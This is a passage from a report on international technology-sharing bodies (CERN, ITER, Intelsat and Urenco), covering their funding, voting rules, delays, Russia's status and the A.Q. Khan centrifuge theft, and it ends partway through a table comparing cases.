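Britain's choices show the same difference. It joined CERN in 1953 but stayed out of Euratom, although it led Western Europe in nuclear engineering and had more to share than any of the six members. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was also staying out of the Common Market, which the six were negotiating alongside Euratom.

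CERN tried once to move closer to energy research. In the late 1950s it sponsored a study group on fusion, which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had until recently kept secret. The participants exchanged reports and tried to avoid duplicating one another's work, but they could not agree on a joint European programme. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, and CERN went back to accelerators.

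### The break with Russia

CERN now has 25 members, the newest being Estonia and Slovenia, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. In recent years it has employed roughly 2,600 staff and spent a little over 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Around 17,000 researchers make up the wider community that uses it, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. Only two countries have ever left: Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. Britain came close to leaving in the 1980s because of a squeeze on its science budget, Stevenson reported at the time in *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*. Money may cause trouble again, as Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, found that the governments had not settled how to fund the next big collider.

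Russia has never been a member of CERN. CERN and Soviet institutes first formalised their cooperation in 1967, and it continued through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The council responded to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine by suspending Russia's observer status in March 2022 and voting in December 2023 to let the cooperation agreement lapse. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives notice (CERN, 2023). Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

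About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By the last week of the collaboration, fewer than 350 still had a Russian affiliation, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that about 90 had found posts elsewhere in Europe or in the United States and could stay, while roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments and promised equipment worth 50 million francs.

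The council made one exception, keeping a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is formally an international body with 16 member countries, but nearly 80 per cent of its budget comes from Russia. Critics told Physics Today that CERN should have ended that agreement too, while others wanted to maintain contact. CERN and the institute can finish existing work but may not start new joint projects.

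CERN could break with Russia because Russia supplied only a small part of its resources and had no vote. In ITER, by contrast, Russia is a full member under the founding treaty and builds parts of the reactor. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still has a role there despite EU sanctions.

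## Why has ITER survived, and why is it so late?

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold hot gas away from the walls. Heating systems will bring two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to about 150 million degrees, hot enough for their nuclei to fuse and release energy. JET, a European tokamak in England, did this in 1997, but it produced only about two thirds as much fusion power as the heating power it used. ITER is meant to produce at least ten times as much, for 300 to 500 seconds at a time, according to slides by Becoulet, a senior manager of the project. It will not generate electricity, and the project describes it as the step between today's research devices and future power plants.

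### From the Geneva summit to a site in Provence

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for the first time in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed on little about weapons, but their joint statement called for broad international cooperation on fusion. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, had promoted the idea. Fusion was a good subject for cooperation because governments had declassified most of the research in the 1950s and no company was close to selling a reactor. Even so, some Pentagon officials worried about passing advanced technology to the Soviet Union.

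The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began work on a concept in 1988, and the partnership moved on to a full engineering design in 1992. The design work didn't commit anyone to building the reactor, which helps explain how the partnership outlasted the Soviet Union. By 1998 the partners had designed a reactor that would have cost around $10 billion. Congress had cut the American fusion budget by about a third two years earlier, and some American physicists doubted that the reactor would reach its target. Congress refused to keep funding the project, and the United States withdrew. Europe, Japan and Russia then designed a smaller reactor at roughly half the cost, finishing in 2001.

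The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes the negotiations that followed. Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia began talks on construction in November 2001. China and the United States joined in February 2003, South Korea joined that June, and India joined in December 2005. Canada, which had offered a site, left at the end of 2003.

By then two sites remained, Cadarache in the south of France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Russia and China backed the French site, while the United States and South Korea backed the Japanese one. Many Europeans suspected that Washington was punishing France for opposing the invasion of Iraq. The stand-off lasted eighteen months, until ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache on 28 June 2005.

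In return, Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for director general and to accept extra Japanese staff. It also gave Japanese suppliers work worth about 10 per cent of the construction cost, paid for out of Europe's share. Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into other fusion projects in Japan.

The seven members signed the agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. The site deal had broken the deadlock, but it meant that nationality helped determine who would run a very difficult engineering project.

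### Who pays, and who makes the parts

Negotiators first planned for Europe, as host, to pay 50 per cent of construction and for every other member to pay 10 per cent. With seven members, that came to 110 per cent, so they scaled the shares down to 45.46 per cent for Europe and 9.09 per cent for each of the others. The extra 10 per cent became a reserve, which the members could release only if they all agreed. Once the reactor is running, Europe will pay 34 per cent, Japan and the United States 13 per cent each, and the other four members 10 per cent each.

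Members pay more than 80 per cent of the construction cost in kind, as manufactured parts and seconded staff. The 2006 plan divided the machine into about 90 packages of work. The European Commission's document describes how a typical package moves from design to delivery:

1. The central organisation in France sets the technical requirements and signs an arrangement with a member's "domestic agency", the body through which that member supplies its share.
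2. The agency chooses a manufacturer and pays it. The central organisation takes part in the selection and monitors the work, but the contract is between the agency and the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer makes the part. The member gets credit for it in "ITER units of account", a notional currency, so a part that costs more than expected is mainly that member's problem.
4. The central organisation receives the part and has to fit it to parts from the other members.

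The plan often split a single component among several countries:

| Component | Makers under the 2006 plan |
|---|---|
| Main vacuum vessel | Europe 80%, South Korea 20% |
| Shielding for the vessel | India |
| Thermal shield | South Korea |
| Windings for the 19 large D-shaped magnets | Europe 10, Japan 9 |
| Superconducting cable for those magnets | Japan 25%; Europe, Russia and South Korea 20% each; US 8%; China 7% |
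| Central magnet | US, using cable from Japan |
| Inner wall facing the hot gas | Europe 30%; Russia and the US 20% each; China, Japan and South Korea 10% each |

ITER ordered one type of cable from six members, which an engineer concerned only with cost and speed would hardly have done. Governments wanted their own companies to learn how to make the parts that a future fusion power station would need. The agreement requires members to license inventions from the project to one another, free of charge, for public fusion research, but a licence doesn't give a company experience in winding a superconducting magnet 17 metres tall. In-kind payment also lets a government spend most of its contribution at home, which is easier to defend in a budget debate than sending cash to France.

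### How one fault holds up other members' work

The reactor's core consists of nine sector modules, which fit together like slices of a cake. Each contains a segment of the vacuum vessel, a thermal shield and two D-shaped magnets, so a single module can combine a Korean vessel segment and shield with magnets from Japan or Europe. If the vessel segment is slightly misshapen, finished magnets from another country stay in storage while the crew corrects it or adapts the parts around it.

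This happened in November 2022, when the project found defects in two first-of-a-kind components, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet. The welding surfaces of some vessel segments deviated from the design, and cooling pipes on the thermal shields had begun to crack. The crew had lowered one module into the pit that May and had to lift it out again for repairs.

The central organisation was responsible for the quality of the whole machine but controlled little of the money. It could not give a late package of work to another country on its own, because the council needed the consent of the members concerned. If an agency fell behind, the director general had to negotiate a recovery plan with it. The agency had to give the central organisation cash to get the part made only if they failed to agree. When a design change made a part more expensive, the two sides also had to agree how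 much credit the member should get for the extra work.

The council could not easily resolve these disputes either. During construction Europe has three votes and the other members have one each, and a decision needs six of the nine. But the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity on the total budget, the sharing of costs, the choice of director general and the main management structure. A single member can block most of the changes a struggling project might need. CERN, by contrast, could pass a budget without unanimity and bought its own parts.

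The treaty also requires an outside review of the management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 review. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes the review's warning that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". Madia's team called the leadership weak and found that the central staff did not treat the domestic agencies' success as their own. The team made eleven recommendations, including a new director general and far fewer senior managers, and told the council to start acting like a board of directors.

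In February 2014, the council approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to ITER (2014). An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, without the same effect. The director general, Osamu Motojima, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people because of their nationality. The council's American chairman, Robert Iotti, replied that Motojima had the power to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

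His successor, the French scientist Bernard Bigot, took over in 2015 and obtained a reserve fund and a board where the central managers and the agencies' heads could settle technical changes. In 2016 Europe transferred two of its seven vessel segments to South Korea to save time. Members could therefore move work between countries when they agreed to, but they had taken ten years to reach that point.

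### The schedule and the bill

The 2006 documents allowed ten years for construction. In the table below, the first two schedules come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, the third from Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024), and the latest from Becoulet's slides. "First plasma" is when the machine first creates the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens.

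| Schedule | First operation | Deuterium–tritium fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | First plasma in 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | First plasma in November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | First plasma in December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | Research operation in 2034 | 2039 |

The jump from 2025 to 2034 in the middle column exaggerates the latest delay. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, the 2016 plan called for a brief test with a current of 100 kiloamperes, followed by years of further assembly. The 2024 plan begins with a more complete machine that can run at 15 megaamperes, 150 times as much. The right-hand column is a fairer guide because the members are paying for deuterium–tritium fusion. Its start date has slipped by thirteen years in all, eight of them in the six years between the 2010 and 2016 schedules.

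The cost is harder to establish. In 2006 officials usually put construction at about €5 billion. By 2010 the European Commission had raised its estimate of Europe's share from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives €22 billion for the whole project. But according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026), the EU's auditors estimated in October 2025 that Europe's contribution alone would be €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before. The two figures must cover different costs, and the auditors probably included later inflation and some spending beyond construction.

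ITER has no reliable total cost because each member buys its parts in its own currency and at its own prices. In 2014 the US Department of Energy estimated that the American share could cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. If every member's costs were in proportion to its share, the whole reactor would cost between $43 billion and $71 billion. That is probably too high, since manufacturing costs less in some member countries, but it shows that the official total is a poor guide to what governments actually spend.

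In June 2014 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the estimated cost of the American part of ITER had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006. The expected completion date had slipped by 20 years, according to FPN's *GAO Completes ITER Review* (2014). GAO also judged that the Department of Energy could not use its estimates to set a baseline, a fixed plan for measuring progress, partly because they were tied to an "unreliable international schedule". The administration asked Congress for only $150 million for the next year because ITER had no firm schedule. The head of the American project office said the smaller sum would delay the work further.

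Progress has been better lately. ITER (2025) reported that in 2024 and 2025 the project did slightly more work than planned and spent less than expected. The crew installed the sixth sector module in July 2026, almost six months early according to ITER (2026), and the seventh on 25 and 26 November. Voltgrid News reports that the last two should be in place by spring or early summer 2027. The crew then has to align the nine sectors and weld them into one sealed chamber. The project is ahead of a schedule that its managers drew up in 2024, after they knew about the defects, so these results are better evidence of the new plan's quality than of the old one's.

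### Would any fusion reactor have been this late?

Critics of ITER's structure argue that the concessions governments made to secure members slowed the project. The site deal is good evidence of such concessions, since Japan gave up Rokkasho partly in exchange for more manufacturing. Madia's findings are good evidence that the structure contributed to the delay, because the faults he described, such as weak leadership and friction between the centre and the agencies, do not come from plasma physics.

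Defenders can answer that nobody had built a machine like this before. The cracked pipes and misshapen vessel segments might have appeared under any management. The switch from beryllium to tungsten for the inner wall, one of the changes ITER listed in its 2024 plan, was also an engineering choice. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the switch added immediate costs but should keep early high-power tests from damaging the wall. Keeping to the 2025 date would have meant running a machine with known defects.

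Fusion projects run by a single government give some idea of how much delay is normal. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory for fusion experiments, opened in 2009 instead of about 2002 and cost far more than its first budget. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, which confines hot gas in a twisted magnetic ring, started in 2015 instead of 2006, at roughly double the planned cost. Princeton's smaller NCSX reactor ran so far over budget that the US Department of Energy cancelled it in 2008, when it was half built.

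Joint projects also vary in whether they start on time. JT-60SA, a tokamak that Europe and Japan built together in Japan as part of the 2005 site deal, was due to start in 2016 but started in 2023. JET, which belonged to a group of European states, took about five years to build and started on time in 1983. Its governments had quarrelled for two years over the site, as ITER's later did. Afterwards they gave a central team the budget and let it place the contracts.

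Delays of seven to nine years therefore seem common for new fusion machines, even under one government. ITER's delay is longer, at thirteen years, but ITER is far larger than the other machines. Novel engineering probably explains more than half of the delay, and the in-kind system much of the rest, especially before 2015. JET is the strongest evidence that international ownership is not itself the problem. It suggests that the damage came from dividing up the manufacturing without giving anyone enough authority over the parts, although JET was a simpler machine and its members were all close allies.

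Seven members with competing industries might never have agreed to fund ITER on JET's terms, which would have meant sending cash to a laboratory in France. Governments could also wait for fusion in a way they could not for a technology moving as fast as AI.

### Why Russia stayed, and why leaving is hard

Russia has remained a member of ITER since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russian representatives attended the June 2026 council meeting (ITER, 2026). Euronews describes this as a dilemma for the EU, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but still relies on Russian expertise and technology.

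The other members had no legal way to expel Russia. The agreement has no article on expulsion, and every party, including Russia, would have to ratify an amendment. Under Article 26, no member could leave during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017. Since then, any member except Europe, the host, can give notice to withdraw, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. A member that leaves after the reactor starts operating must also help pay to dismantle it.

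The division of labour would have made a break with Russia expensive even without these rules. Under the 2006 plan, Russia was the only supplier of the switches and circuits that control and discharge the magnets' power, and of several parts inside the vessel. It was also making one of the large ring-shaped magnets, which left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, nine months into the war. If the other members had shut Russia out, they would have needed new suppliers for parts that take years to make. Russia would have lost access to the machine after paying most of its share.

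The legal barriers to leaving ITER are weaker than they look, because no clause in the treaty could force Congress to pay. In 2014 Article 26 barred the United States from withdrawing for another three years, but Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the Department of Energy, threatened to delete the American contribution from the budget. Congress kept paying. The work already under way in American factories probably did more than Article 26 to keep the United States in.

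Each member also had less reason to leave once it had spent so much on the project. That has helped ITER survive changes of government, a leaked report on its management and a war. A national project with the same record would have been easier to cancel, as the experience of the physicists at Princeton shows.

### Members that are also competitors

ITER was never a monopoly project, and its members are now using what they have learned to build reactors of their own. China set up a state company, China Fusion Energy, in 2025 and aims for commercial use of fusion by 2050. In September 2026 the company signed a cooperation agreement with ITER in Vienna, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). Chinese engineers are also building a tokamak at Hefei that they hope will produce net fusion power well before ITER does.

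Europe is hedging too. World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026) reported that France's research minister announced a ten-year national strategy in November, during a visit that included the ITER site. On 2 December the European Commission published plans for the rules and finance that companies would need to build the EU's first commercial fusion plants. It wants the framework ready by 2034, when ITER should start research. Feore notes that the strategy does not favour any particular technology, so it leaves room for designs unlike ITER's.

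Britain has gone furthest towards working alone. It took part in ITER through Euratom until Brexit, and in 2023 the government chose to spend the money on a domestic programme rather than rejoin. Its fusion agency is now seeking contractors for £138 million of work on a prototype power plant called STEP, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026). Article 26 did not prevent this, because Britain had never been a party in its own right.

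Private companies have promised to move faster still. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at MIT, is building a much smaller tokamak with magnets made from newer superconductors. It first planned to switch the machine on in 2025 and later moved the date to 2027, a much shorter delay than ITER's. ITER has responded by sharing its knowledge with such firms. They can also buy from suppliers that gained experience making ITER's parts, such as Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, which worked on Europe's last vacuum vessel segment (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). If, in the next few years, one of the newcomers gets more energy out of its plasma than it puts in, ITER's members will have to decide what they still want from a reactor that will not burn its full fuel until 2039.

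## Have states ever shared a technology that was both strategic and profitable?

ITER's members share fusion technology, which has not yet made anyone money by generating power, but Intelsat and Urenco soon had paying customers. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created Urenco under a treaty signed in 1970. It enriches uranium for power stations, using a process that can also make material for bombs.

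### Why the United States wanted partners in space

By April 1961 the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides what could be done to win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells this history to recommend Intelsat as a model for AI, so its dates are safer to rely on than its conclusion that Intelsat succeeded.

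The obvious alternative was to leave satellites to AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States and told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build its own system. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits. Satellites in these orbits move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, along with expensive ground stations. Most of the traffic was between America and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else.

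American officials wanted to reach poorer countries before the Soviet Union did, so they preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The Defense Department liked them too, because it hoped to send everything except classified messages over the civilian network.

The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it could not have run a global network without other countries' consent. Foreign governments had to allow ground stations on their territory, and an international body, in which each state had one vote, allocated radio frequencies. Sharing also served American strategic interests, because the United States wanted prestige and influence from the network and gained more of both as more countries joined. The atomic bomb, by contrast, was less valuable to the country that had it once any other country had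 one too.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc to get better terms. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight, and kept the talks out of the UN, where they expected Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country.

### What members paid and what they got back

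Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, in 1962 to represent the United States in the project. Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the general public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, two months before the international agreement.

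COMSAT also managed the whole system. It designed the programme, ran the satellites and placed the contracts. A committee of the members supervised this work, but COMSAT held most of the committee's votes.

The financial rules are in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the main agreement and could name a telephone company or post office to put up the money. The system worked like this:

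1. Each member had a quota, based on estimates of its international telephone traffic, and paid that share of the cost. On the first budget of $200 million, Japan's 2 per cent came to $4 million and COMSAT's 61 per cent to $122 million.
2. Members owned the satellites in the same proportions.
3. Users paid a standard charge for each unit of capacity. The charge covered running costs, the declining value of the satellites and a return on the capital.
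4. The parts of the charge for declining value and return on capital went back to the members according to their quotas.

A member whose share of satellite use was smaller than its quota could thus earn money from members that used the satellites more. No member had to contribute beyond the first $200 million, and any member could leave on three months' notice after settling its debts.

Under Intelsat's rules, COMSAT had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread contracts among member countries, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. ITER's members, by contrast, divided up the manufacturing before anyone asked for bids. Intelsat's approach was better for the engineering, but it offered less to European firms, which at first could seldom match American ones.

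Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for the shared system. The agreement exempted inventions and data relating to rockets. A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead, so the United States shared the satellites but kept the more dangerous technology to itself.

### Who could block a decision?

Votes on the committee were equal to quotas. Forethought puts the initial American quota at 60.1 per cent, but the list attached to the treaty gives 61.0. The treaty's figure must be right, because only it fits the guarantee of a permanent American majority. Quotas would shrink to make room for new members, who could hold at most 17 per cent in total. At that limit, an American quota of 60.1 per cent would have fallen to 49.9, while one of 61.0 would have fallen to 50.6, close to the 50.5 that Forethought gives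 as the minimum.

At the start, the fifteen European signatories held a total of 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5. COMSAT could pass ordinary decisions alone, because they needed only a majority of the votes cast. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts, user charges and the type of satellite, needed COMSAT's votes plus at least 12.5 more. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 for the choice of satellites for the first global network, and for budgets, contracts and launches for the early phases.

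| Decision | Votes needed in 1964 | Could Europe block it alone? | Could Canada, Australia and Japan block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A majority | No | No |
| Important | 73.5 | Yes: everyone else had only 69.5 | No: the US and Europe had 91.5 |
| Some important decisions after 60 days | 69.5 | No: everyone else had exactly 69.5 | No |

Europe could block an important decision only if it stayed almost completely united. With Canada, Australia and Japan on its side, COMSAT was four votes short of the 73.5 it needed. West Germany and France each had 6.1 votes and Britain had 8.4, so any one of them could have made up the difference. Italy and Switzerland could also have done so together, with 4.2.

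After 60 days, the United States could go ahead with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan, but it needed all three. If Japan had sided with Europe, the others would have had 67.5 votes and the proposal would have failed. Britain's 8.4 votes were 0.1 too few to replace those of all three. Negotiators seem to have set the quotas with these sums in mind.

The other members together had only 39 votes, so they could not pass an important decision against the United States. New members also gradually weakened Europe's position, because the number of votes required beyond the American share was fixed. Once new members on the committee held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they could join COMSAT, Canada, Australia and Japan to reach the threshold without European help. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so the thresholds probably affected how seriously the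 Americans took an objection more than they affected the outcome of votes.

### From American control to private ownership

European governments accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. It required the committee to report on a permanent arrangement by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position at the conference. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to accept less influence later.

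This was a better exchange than any Washington and Moscow found in 1946, but the allies had little protection if the United States delayed. The members had promised only to try to bring a permanent agreement into force by January 1970, and the interim rules would continue until they did. The conference opened on time in February 1969. A compromise proposed by Japan and Australia helped break the deadlock the following year, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

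The new agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Members also got a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the Americans had wanted to keep excluding.

Intelsat worked well. It launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, was founded in 1971 and stayed small.

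American control over launches helped protect Intelsat's near-monopoly. A 1965 presidential directive barred launches from the United States of communications satellites that were not part of Intelsat, and Europe had no suitable rocket of its own until Ariane flew in 1979. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and a European regional network began operating in the early 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. Four years later the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened, and cables came to carry most telephone calls between rich countries.

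Intelsat could not easily respond to this competition because its rules required it to charge the same prices in every country. When it cut prices to keep business in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it had few competitors. Rich members lost interest in paying for the lower prices in poor countries. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to care who supplied satellite links to developing countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

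### How three governments pooled their centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs around 90. In a gas centrifuge, a uranium compound spins very fast in a tube, and the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so operators connect thousands of them in series. The same machines can make fuel or weapons material, depending on how they are arranged. A centrifuge plant is also much easier to hide than the huge diffusion plants the Americans built in the 1940s.

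No single country invented the centrifuge. *More centrifuge history* (2012), a post on the nuclear secrecy blog Restricted Data, traces it from an Austrian working in the Soviet Union to the United States and Britain, and then to the company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. By the late 1960s, all three countries were developing centrifuges and expected nuclear power to grow rapidly. Britain already had nuclear weapons, while the other two had just signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without them.

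Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (UK Treaty Series, 1971) bars each party from exploiting the centrifuge commercially except through the partnership, and requires a state that wants to start its own commercial research to offer it to the joint companies first. Urenco therefore had a monopoly among its members, but only over commercial work.

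Each country also had to license its existing patents to the partnership free of charge. A group with one expert from each state would judge how much each country's earlier work had contributed to the first joint plant, and the companies would pay royalties accordingly. This let the governments start building before they had agreed whose technology was worth most. On the four-step scale of surrender, Urenco comes closer than CERN or ITER to transferring an existing national capability, because the partners put working programmes into it.

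A Joint Committee with one representative from each of the three governments supervises the Urenco companies and makes every decision unanimously. It must approve the sites of major plants and any transfer of centrifuge information or equipment to other countries, and it can give the companies binding orders. The companies find customers and build capacity. Any of the three governments can veto an export, whereas under Intelsat's interim rules the largest investor could outvote everyone else on routine matters.

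The arrangement has lasted. The British and Dutch governments still own a third of Urenco each, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON own the rest. In June 2026 the company was expanding to meet a record order book, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026).

### Common secrets, national guards

The British government told Parliament that the treaty's rules on secrecy, safeguards and supervision were "expressly designed" to limit the spread of nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1972). The three states agreed on equivalent grades of secrecy and minimum standards of protection. A state that received a secret document could not downgrade it without the sender's consent. Visitors to restricted areas needed advance written accreditation that stated how long it was valid and the highest grade of secret they could see.

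But each government applied the rules in its own territory. If secrets leaked, it had to inform the others "without delay", and it alone would investigate and prosecute.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, exposed the weakness of this system. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory that was a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the Almelo plant, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

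According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that was to go into production at Almelo. He was allowed to take documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and colleagues saw him in the production area with a writing pad. The file is inconsistent about his clearance. In one passage he could see nothing above "restricted", the lowest grade, and in another the Dutch had cleared him for secret material.

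Nationals of other countries needed the Joint Committee's express agreement to see confidential information. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told Parliament that nobody had asked for this agreement in Khan's case (Hansard (1979)). The Dutch took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975 after he aroused suspicion, and he returned to Pakistan that year. They did not tell the committee he had left, and reported the breach only long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after the press reported the allegations.

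The delay may have done as much harm as the original lapse. Khan, now in Pakistan, kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, and Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. Pakistani buyers were also looking for inverters, electrical devices that control a centrifuge's speed. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had forced the debate, argued that Britain would have recognised the purpose of such orders sooner if the Dutch had spoken up. British export controls on inverters took effect only in November 1978.

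A secret Dutch government inquiry found that Khan had been able to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). For years before a Dutch radio programme quoted the inquiry in January 2005, the usual assumption had been that he stole outdated designs. A Dutch court sentenced him to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality, and he was not retried (SP, *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb*, 2016).

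Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) reports that Khan admitted in 2004 to selling enrichment technology to other countries. His customers included Libya, Iran and North Korea.

Sharing made the theft worse in one respect, because a lapse in the Netherlands exposed German designs as well as Dutch ones. Separate national programmes might not have been safe either, since Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, which was under far tighter control. The committee's rule on foreign nationals would probably have kept Khan out if the Dutch had applied it. The three governments had operated for eight years without a reliable way to check whether each country was following the rules. In 1979 they concluded that the rules were adequate in principle and agreed to regular reports on compliance.

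The partners later found a better way to protect the designs when they sold plants abroad. A separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), now develops and manufactures the centrifuges. Urenco owns ETC jointly with its French competitor, Orano. ETC supplies the machines as sealed "black boxes", so a customer can run a plant without learning how to build them. Urenco's plant in New Mexico and Orano's in France both use centrifuges supplied this way.

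### What the partners kept for themselves

Intelsat and Urenco both began among allies, so neither shows that rivals will share a profitable strategic technology. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but stayed out, and the three Urenco governments all belonged to NATO. Khan's theft suggests that even close allies may hide an embarrassing breach from one another.

The military uses of both technologies also stayed mostly outside the sharing arrangements. Armed forces set up their own classified satellite systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. France, the United States and the Soviet Union went on enriching uranium in their own plants after the Treaty of Almelo. The treaty stopped its members from competing with one another commercially, but it did not oblige any other country to stop and did not end Britain's weapons programme.

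Britain is now testing how much the treaty allows it to do. In November 2024 the government announced that it was exploring ways to make nuclear fuel for defence again (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). On 29 June 2026 Urenco disclosed that Britain had formally asked it to help. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and Britain has depended on American supplies since it stopped making its own in 1962.

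*United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) says that Urenco's founding treaty does not rule out such support. The treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs but does not mention submarine fuel. Its ban on members using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial use, so Britain could build a separate military plant. The treaty's restriction on helping a country acquire nuclear weapons would not prevent this either, because it guards against new nuclear powers and Britain already had the bomb.

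Britain's partners could still obstruct the plan through their votes in ETC, which would supply the machines. The Dutch government seems unlikely to do so. It told parliament that when Urenco began, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement by July. The International Panel on Fissile Materials expects the project to go ahead, probably in a dedicated plant that Urenco would not own and that would fall outside the treaty's safeguards.

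## What separates the agreements that worked from those that failed?

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands put working centrifuge programmes into a joint enterprise, yet Argentina and Chile would not share Antarctica, where nobody could farm. Any explanation of when states accept international control must account for both facts. The usual explanations are how much a state must give up, whether others can check that it complies, how early the talks take place, what the leading state wants, how the parties vote and what they get in return.

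The best evidence comes from three pairs of cases that have much in common: the Antarctic proposals of 1948 and 1959, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and CERN and Euratom. The table includes both cases in each pair. The "leading state" is the one with the most advanced programme or, for Antarctica, the United States.

| Case | Result | What states had to give up | Could others check safely? | Before the stakes were high? | Leading state | Decisions | Rewards |
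|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No agreement | US bombs; Soviet secrecy | No | No | Proposed it, half-heartedly | No veto on punishment | Peaceful atomic energy |
| Antarctica, 1948 | No agreement | Sole control of claimed land | No provision | Mostly | Proposed it | Two-thirds majority | None |
| Antarctica, 1959 | In force and at peace | Military use | Yes | Mostly | In favour | Consensus | None |
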